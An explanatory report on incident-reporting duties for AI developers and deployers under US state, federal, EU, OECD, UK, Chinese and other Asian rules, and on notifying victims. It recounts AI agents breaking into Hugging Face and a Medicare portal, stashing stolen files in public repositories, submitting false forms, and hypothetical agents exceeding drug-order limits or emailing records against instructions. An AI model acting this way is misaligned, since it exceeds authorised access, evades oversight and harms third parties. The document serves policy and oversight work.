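The Office's reporting form only has to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer can amend its report later, so it doesn't have to know the cause before filing. The question about internal use shows that the duty can cover models the developer has never released.

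Members of the public can use the same reporting channel. The Office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

#### Confidentiality and penalties

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office or the state Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

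From 1 January 2027, the Office must also produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Throughout 2026, outsiders had no statutory source for even the number of incident reports. The yearly report may not add much detail, because so few companies train frontier models that a description of one unusual incident could easily identify the developer.

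A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum per violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but doesn't face this penalty.

Large frontier developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the Office to a danger before it causes an incident, but they rely on the developer's own assessment.

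### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter deadline, requiring a report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 and requires reports to contain the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, says that the New York Attorney General enforces the Act and individuals can't sue under it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for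 later ones.

Accounts of when the 72 hours begin differ slightly. According to Axios, they begin when the developer determines that an incident occurred. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a release from the bill's sponsor, the duty applies when a developer reasonably believes that one has occurred. Both descriptions predate the final amendment. A developer preparing for January would be wise to count from reasonable belief, which can come days or weeks before a formal determination.

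Illinois law is clearer. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reproduces the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, which has the same four parts as California's. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in California.

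In Illinois, developers report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests. The agency's anonymised yearly summaries begin on 1 January 2029, two years after California's. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

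Illinois is also the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits cover a developer's safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor might therefore notice that a developer has no reliable way to recognise incidents it must report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
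|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Reasonable belief that one has occurred, in the sponsor's account; a determination, in Axios' | Facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
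| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The event that starts a reporting period can matter as much as the period's length. Suppose a developer has good reason on 1 March 2027 to believe that its model caused an injury, and confirms it on 11 March. Its Illinois report is due on 4 March. Its California report could be due on 16 March or 26 March, because SB 53 doesn't specify whether "discovering" an incident means first having good evidence of it or confirming it. A developer that has to report in all three states will probably prepare one report and send it within 72 hours.

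### General rules on cybersecurity and personal data

Most companies that have an incident involving an AI system have never trained a frontier model, so their reporting duties come from laws that apply whether or not AI was involved. An explainer published on the broadcaster CNA's website on 16 September 2026 describes the main ones.

#### The SEC's four-business-day rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business.

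The deadline runs from the determination, not from the break-in or its discovery, but the SEC expects companies to make that determination without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The rule covers a company's own systems and information. If a developer's agent breaks into a listed supplier, the supplier has to consider whether the damage is material to its own investors. A listed developer has to do the same if the agent compromised the developer's systems while getting out. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, an incident can reveal a lot about the safety of its models and still be too small to matter to investors.

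The rule does not apply to private companies. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, according to Hoefer's article, and would have to follow the rule once listed.

#### State breach-notification laws

All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require notice to a regulator. No comprehensive federal law requires this, but narrower federal laws cover certain companies in fields such as healthcare and finance.

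These laws typically require the company that owns the data to notify the people affected, and a supplier that only holds the data to notify the owner. After the Fireworks break-in, for example, Fireworks warned Notion, which then warned its customers. The duties of the company that lost the data are probably much the same whether the intruder was a criminal or somebody else's AI agent. But that company can't notify anyone until it knows about the intrusion, so a developer that discovers the intrusion and delays reporting it also delays the victim's notices.

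Many of the state laws list types of personal information, such as Social Security numbers and driving licence numbers. A transcript of someone's chatbot conversations can be far more private than these numbers without containing any of the listed information.

#### CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) provides for organisations in fields such as energy, healthcare, finance and information technology to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA. A covered organisation would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to write the rule that defines who and what the law covers.

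CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. The duty begins only when a final rule takes effect, so an organisation needs to check the rule's current status before relying on these deadlines. Under the 2024 proposal, most large companies in the covered sectors would have to report, and a break-in through a cloud provider or other supplier could be reportable. The rule could therefore apply to both a hospital that uses an AI product and the company that hosts the product. The law concerns compromised systems, so it probably would not cover an agent that submits a false form without breaking into anything.

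#### Gaps between the general rules

CNA points out that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or special rule for its industry. Any public claims the company makes about its safeguards must still be accurate. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI systems or conceals known weaknesses, but this power does not create a duty to report incidents.

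### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. A few days later, the task force held its first formal meeting and assigned Emil Michael, the Department of War's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day.

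The demand probably isn't legally binding. A White House task force can't create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. Such a duty requires a statute, or a rule or order from an agency that Congress has authorised to issue one. In September, CNA found no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

Developers don't have to report incidents under Michael's assignment either, because he was asked to design a channel for reports, not to make its use mandatory. The government could require some companies to use the channel by writing this into their contracts. Developers also have practical reasons to cooperate. In June, they saw Anthropic withdraw two models on the day it received a government directive.

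The task force is looking at a broader range of incidents than the October practices cover, since Hoefer includes jailbreaks in that range. Michael's process could therefore cover cases that the agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out, such as an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

The demand to report "immediately" also needs a starting point. If that point is detection, the demand would have done little about the false police tip, which Anthropic took 72 days to detect.

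California's SB 53 could make a voluntary federal standard enforceable. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but violates California law if it fails to meet them. The October practices would be a poor fit for designation because reporting under them is voluntary. Illinois has a similar provision, but any federal substitute there must also include independent audits.

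### The main bills in Congress

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would have the Department of Commerce decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering it. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees.

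Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists what developers would have to report:

- a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown;
- unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them;
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can accelerate the development of more powerful AI by itself;
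- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

This list is much broader than California's definition. A theft of weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, and so would a dangerous capability that a developer found in testing, before any incident. The bill is also more flexible about which models it covers, because Commerce would set thresholds based on what models can do rather than how much computing power went into them. Until Commerce set those thresholds, though, no developer would know whether the bill covered it.

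Developers could send an initial report and add to it later. If the 48 hours start when Commerce receives a report, Congress might hear about a grave incident up to nine days after the developer discovered it.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and several colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would set national standards for incident reporting, transparency, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a June draft. That draft would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte promises "timely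 reporting of serious safety incidents", a phrase that sets no deadline and does not define "serious".

The bill matters to the states because it belongs to a wider package that would affect their laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the June draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and that the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the draft, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law.

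A single national report would save developers some duplicated work during an emergency. But if the federal deadline were longer than 72 hours, or fewer incidents had to be reported, New York and Illinois could lose stronger rules soon after they took effect. President Trump had already signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws, according to Axios. Unlike an Act of Congress, though, an executive order can't displace a state law by itself.

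#### Status of the bills

Both bills were still proposals in mid-September 2026. The FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He also told an industry conference that lawmakers could combine the parts of the package into one bill, which could be ready for a floor vote in December. The Senate would have to pass the bill too. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

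One of the Senate's own proposals, according to CNA, would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that AI companies are taking precautions against harm. This is a duty to take precautions rather than to report incidents.

### Which duties fall on developers and which on deployers

The state AI laws put the duty to report on the company that trained the model. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model isn't a frontier developer under SB 53. Fine-tuning that model probably wouldn't make the bank one either, because the definition depends on the computing power the bank itself has used or intends to use. The federal bills are similar. Moran's bill covers developers. According to Saxena, the FRONTIER Act would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other companies' AI tools.

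The general rules, by contrast, depend on whose systems, data or investors an incident affects. They often apply to the deployer, and to a developer only when its own systems or data are involved.

Suppose a publicly traded hospital group in California uses an agent built on a developer's frontier model. The agent gets around a limit on drug orders, and a patient is injured. The agent also sends patient records to an outside address.

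The developer must decide whether the incident was a loss of control that caused bodily injury. If it was, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report it, or 24 hours if other patients are in imminent danger. The hospital has no duty to report under SB 53, but it must handle the exposed records under health privacy and breach-notification laws. It must also decide whether the incident is material to its investors.

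The hospital will almost certainly learn of the injury first. SB 53 doesn't require the hospital to tell the developer, and the developer's 15 days to report don't start until the developer discovers the incident. The hospital could use the public reporting channel, but the Office doesn't have to review reports sent that way. A contract that requires each party to tell the other promptly would be more reliable.

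## Reporting duties in the European Union and internationally

A European hospital whose AI agent injures a patient will eventually have a legal duty to tell the company that supplied the agent, provided that the agent counts as a high-risk system. The duty comes from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act has separate reporting rules for models and for the products that companies build with them:

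- Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which include the frontier models. Their providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.
- Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Their providers generally report to a national authority in the country where the incident happened.

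A provider is whoever puts a model or system on the market under its own name. The provider of a frontier model is usually its developer, but the provider of a high-risk system may be a company that built its product on someone else's model. One incident can therefore require reports from two companies.

### The definition of a serious incident

Both articles use the same term. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

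- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an incident but sets a higher threshold. A power cut that engineers reverse within the hour would not meet the infrastructure test, though it would still count if it caused a death. An event that only came close to causing harm isn't a serious incident.

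Fundamental rights are the broadest item in the EU's definition of a serious incident, and California's definition has no equivalent. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an agent that exposes private records could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. It is unclear from the Act, for example, whether copying a developer's model weights counts as "serious harm to property" when the developer still has the originals.

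Article 55's coverage of unreleased models is also unclear. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model used internally can still be covered if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. An incident involving only that model might have fallen outside Article 55. OpenAI notified EU authorities anyway, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

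### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It sets no minimum revenue. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the computing threshold is under review.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, but it doesn't set a number of days. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before enforcement could begin. The Commission can now fine a provider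 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### Deadlines by type of harm

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods. It is one chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act. Its deadlines for a first report mostly match those in the European Commission's *Article 73* text:

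| Result of the incident | Code of Practice (frontier models) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement: a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people in several member states | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
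| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, a company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even without proof. It may delay the report in exceptional circumstances.

The Code's reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, while Article 73's starts when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer learns of the incident. A developer that reads about a break-in in the news would therefore have no deadline under the Code until it had some reason to connect the break-in to its model.

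The five-day category doesn't fit the Act very well, because a cybersecurity breach isn't one of the four results in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a theft of weights that harms nobody else may have a deadline under the Code without clearly being a serious incident. A cautious signatory would report it within five days.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August 2026 and notified the Australian agency on 10 September. If the portal had belonged to an EU country and the breach had counted as a serious incident, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before the actual notification. But that report would have gone to the AI Office, so the portal's owner would not necessarily have learned of the breach any sooner.

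#### What a report contains

The first report has to include seven items, as far as the company knows them:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

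Later reports add a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They also add any related patterns from the company's monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The commitment doesn't cover near misses anywhere else, so the AI Office may hear about them only after a related serious incident.

While an incident remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Suppose a company learns on 3 March 2027 that its model took part in a serious cyberattack, and reports on the last permitted day, 8 March. Updates are due by 5 April and 3 May. If the company resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July.

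An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risk. The company is the first to judge whether it has done this, and the Code sets no limit on how long an incident may stay open. The updates required every four weeks make it harder to leave an incident open without explanation, though they only have to include new information "as available".

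Signatories also agree to look for incidents outside their own records, for example in police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. They have to tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report incidents. They keep their documentation for at least five years. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, signatories can cover them in one report but must submit it by the deadline for the first incident.

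On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, a network of law firms, cautions in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it is unclear whether this principle will hold in practice. A company's lawyers may well share that doubt, since the form asks for details that could help an opponent in court.

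#### What signing changes

Reporting under Article 55 is mandatory whether or not a company signs the voluntary Code. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, but it gets no legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A company that hasn't signed must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies, which could involve more paperwork and less certainty.

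The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident commitment. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, though Euronews (2025) notes that Meta still has to comply with the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list. If a Chinese developer that hasn't signed offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must comply with Article 55 but not with the Code's deadlines.

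### Article 73 and high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The periods in the table are maximums. If someone has died, the provider must report immediately once it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This doesn't stop it from switching off a dangerous system, but engineers would have to notify the authorities before testing a new model version on the only copy. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report and immediately inform the Commission of any serious incident.

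#### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page announced a draft and a reporting form on 26 September, almost eight weeks late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty partly as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns, and partly as a way to hold providers, and to some extent users, accountable. The draft doesn't cover Article 55.

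The draft is meant to clarify the vague terms, separate the duties of providers from those of deployers, and explain how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* concludes from the draft's examples that the Commission wants a broad scope. It also describes a simpler regime for sectors that already have equivalent duties, such as critical infrastructure. Providers in those sectors would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the sector's own rules. The Act similarly limits Article 73 reporting for medical devices.

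#### The deployer's duty to inform the provider

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. A deployer that can't reach the provider takes over the reporting duty. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting* recommends that deployers prepare to notify the data protection authority at the same time, because a report under the AI Act doesn't replace that notice.

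The rule requires a hospital to warn the developer, which the Californian hospital would have had to do only under a contract. But if a provider learns from one hospital that its agent is dangerous, Article 26(5) doesn't require it to warn the other hospitals that use the same agent.

#### Later dates under the 2026 Omnibus

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers the deployer's duty in Article 26.

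Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus left unchanged, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that Article 73 covers no systems until December 2027, so a company that reports an incident with an AI recruitment agent before then is probably doing so voluntarily.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so many older systems will stay outside the rules. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

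The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. The provider normally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority if the same company or corporate group develops both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. The AI Office then promptly passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. A frontier developer that sells its own recruitment agent would therefore normally send both kinds of report to the AI Office. Exceptions include some systems that financial institutions and police forces provide.

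### Cybersecurity, finance and data protection

Three older EU laws apply whether or not an incident involves AI. The NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in important sectors, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial companies, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in every sector.

| Law | When it applies | First notice | Later notices |
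|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | A significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector, such as energy, health or cloud computing | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness | Fuller notice within 72 hours of awareness; final report within a month of that notice |
| DORA | A major technology incident at a financial company | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the intermediate report |
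| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | To the data protection authority within 72 hours of awareness | To the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |

The first deadlines under NIS2 and DORA are shorter than any in Article 73. The GDPR's 72-hour limit is longer than Article 73's two-day limit but much shorter than its 10-day and 15-day limits. In a hypothetical case, a Slovenian bank uses an agent from an outside provider to assess loan applications. While checking where applicants work, the agent sends 2,300 people's income records to an outside address, against its instructions. The bank discovers this at 9:00 on Monday 6 March 2028 and classifies it as a major incident at 11:00.

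The bank's first DORA notice is due at 15:00 the same day, and its GDPR notice by 9:00 on Thursday. It doesn't report under NIS2, because DORA replaces that law for financial companies. It must tell the agent's provider immediately. If the leak counts as a breach of fundamental rights and Article 73 applies to the agent, the provider's report is due no later than 21 March, a deadline counted from the day the bank found out.

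By then the financial regulator and the data protection authority would have known about the leak for well over a week. However, neither authority's reporting rules are designed to establish why the agent ignored its instructions or whether it might do the same at another bank. Those answers are more likely to come from the AI Act report.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD's 2025 framework is a standard set of questions that governments can build into their own reporting systems. For its 29 criteria, Perset and colleagues took ten, such as the country and the people affected, that appeared in at least three of their four sources, and added 19 to cover information that those ten missed. Most of the questions have a fixed list of answers, which makes reports easier to compare.

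Anyone can fill in a report, including a user, an affected person or a charity. The bank's report might look like this, with the mandatory criteria first:

| Criterion | Answer |
|---|---|
| Title (mandatory) | Loan agent sends applicants' records to an outside address |
| Description (mandatory) | The agent was checking applicants' employers and emailed 2,300 income records, against its instructions |
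| Link between the AI system and the incident (mandatory) | Direct cause |
| Submitter (mandatory) | Compliance officer at the bank, a user of the system |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | The agent's log and the bank's record of outgoing email |
| Severity (mandatory) | Incident |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | Human or fundamental rights |
| Date (optional) | 6 March 2028 |
| People affected (optional) | Consumers |
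| Level of autonomy (optional) | High, with no person approving each action |
| Action taken (optional) | The bank suspended the agent |

The other severity grades are hazard, serious hazard, serious incident and disaster, so the form can also record near misses. Optional questions cover the training data, the interaction of several AI systems and the steps to reproduce the incident.

The seven mandatory criteria do not include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, or the company that developed it. This lets an outsider complete the form without knowing which model a product uses, but an authority might then fail to notice that several reports concern the same model. The framework lets governments make more of the criteria mandatory, and for frontier systems the name and version would be sensible additions.

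The OECD expects a standard format for incident reports to help countries cooperate on AI risks before they escalate. Its policy register lists the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as active and non-binding. Perset and colleagues planned to test the framework by opening the OECD's incident monitor to public submissions. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to be consistent with it. Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws require companies to use the framework, so its influence depends mostly on whether regulators copy its questions into their own forms.

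### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general law on reporting AI incidents. The AI Security Institute works with developers by agreement and has no legal power to demand incident reports from them.

Companies therefore rely on the general rules. The UK GDPR gives them 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the data protection regulator. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 give the same period to operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, and to certain digital services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, proposed a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72. It also extended the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. If an outside agent broke into a British hospital, the hospital might have to report the incident under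 these rules, but they don't require the agent's developer to report what its model did.

AI software that counts as a medical device falls under Great Britain's medical device regulations, which since June 2025 have required manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a serious threat to public health.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, report to the authorities and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. If the provider finds someone using the service for illegal activity, it must restrict or end that person's access, keep records and report the activity. This second duty covers many misuse incidents. British and American providers have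 no general duty to report misuse.

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures have been in force since 1 November 2025. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report an incident rated at or above the second-lowest of four severity grades within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. Both groups must also send a summary within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

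These measures don't mention frontier models, but they define incidents to include harm from software defects and malfunctions as well as attacks. If an agent disabled a company's network without any attacker being involved, the outage could therefore be reportable, provided the damage was large enough. A very short deadline gets the authorities involved early, but a report written within an hour will often be wrong about the cause, and the operator may not yet know that an agent was responsible.

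### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's framework law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies whose systems exceed a set amount of training compute to identify and reduce risks, and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to AI safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This requirement gives the ministry information about a company's preparations but doesn't set a deadline for reporting each incident.

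Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, is closer to the European model. Developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or withdraw a system involved in a serious incident and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly. A developer whose agent causes harm in several countries could have to report the same incident to several governments that each have their own definition of "serious".

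## Telling affected parties, other developers and the public

Authorities don't necessarily pass incident reports on to victims, so a developer can meet every reporting deadline and still leave the victim uninformed. The victim usually needs to hear first, since it may need to change passwords and warn customers. The makers of any software that the agent exploited need to hear next, along with other developers whose agents might do the same. The public can generally wait a little longer, but it needs an account that outsiders can check.

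### Why a victim may not know

An agent that logs in with a real password looks much like the account's owner. In an update to its first public report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had used exposed logins for four accounts on four outside services. In two of the accounts, the agents only read data, so the owners would have found nothing missing or changed.

The victim may also trace the attack to the wrong source from its logs. The agents attacked Hugging Face from another company's machine and relayed data through public web services, so a network address alone would not have led to OpenAI. Thousands of failed attempts also hid the few that worked, according to an explanation from Hugging Face quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes.

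### What a useful notice contains

In an invented case, an agent under evaluation finds an exposed password for a ferry company's booking server and copies a passenger list. A useful notice to the ferry company might include:

| Item | Example | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, with the time zone | 21:14 on 3 May to 00:52 on 4 May, UTC | Search the right part of its logs |
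| Accounts and systems | The "timetable-editor" account on the booking server | Change the right password first |
| Actions and changes | Copied a list of 340 passengers; created one new account | Warn the passengers and delete the account |
| Where the data went | A public file-sharing page, until 10 May | Judge whether strangers could have copied it |
| Transcript | The agent's commands and the server's replies | Check the developer's summary |
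| Indicators to search for | Two network addresses and the name of a file the agent left behind | Find activity that the developer missed |
| Unknowns | Whether anyone else used the new account | Decide what to investigate itself |
| Contact | A named engineer, a telephone number and a case number | Ask questions and confirm that the notice is genuine |

The developer has to remove other victims' data from the transcript before sending it. It also has to say whether it still holds a copy of the stolen list.

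Companies could easily forget to say where the data went. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents stored tools and stolen files in public repositories. A monitoring company found two of these repositories, listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, according to its report in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. Many of the stolen files were largely intact. An owner who knew only that the agents had taken a file could have assumed that nobody outside OpenAI and Hugging Face had seen it.

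Hugging Face had to write its first notice before it knew who was affected. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity, gave an email address for questions and promised to contact affected parties directly. It said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that the attackers had moved through its systems "over a weekend". It gave no exact dates or times, so users could narrow their review only to a few days.

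#### Getting the notice to the right person

An email from a stranger claiming that an AI agent broke into the recipient's server looks like a scam. A developer can make the warning more credible by sending it to the security contact on the recipient's website, phoning, or asking the national cyber agency to confirm it. Australia's cyber security centre, for example, runs a 24-hour hotline. OpenAI instead emailed a public tip-off address about the Medicare breach, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours.

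OpenAI later told an Australian inquiry that its response had not been good enough. That is a fair description, because OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the breach and then used a poor channel, which caused a second, smaller delay. The hotline would have fixed only the second delay.

### Passing the notice along

The developer often has no direct contact with the person who suffered the harm. In the Hugging Face case, a warning from OpenAI might have had to pass through:

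- Hugging Face, to reach the owners of private datasets;
- Modal, to reach the customer whose machine the agents used as a base;
- the unnamed storage company, to reach the user whose account held stolen material.

OpenAI promised in July to keep notifying the owners of the affected services directly, which left those owners to tell their users. An owner may see little urgency in doing so if its platform is intact, as Modal's was, even though a customer has lost control of a machine.

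The same problem arises when a warning reaches the customer through a deployer. If each company takes three days to study a warning before passing it on, a customer two steps down the chain receives it nearly a week after the developer sends it. A deployer can shorten the delay by forwarding the times and indicators immediately and sending its own assessment later. It should forward them unedited, because a summary such as "a supplier had a security event" gives the customer nothing to search for.

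### Telling the software's maker

When an agent escapes through a flaw in somebody else's software, other users of that software may have the same flaw. Security researchers handle such discoveries through coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The finder privately tells the software's maker.
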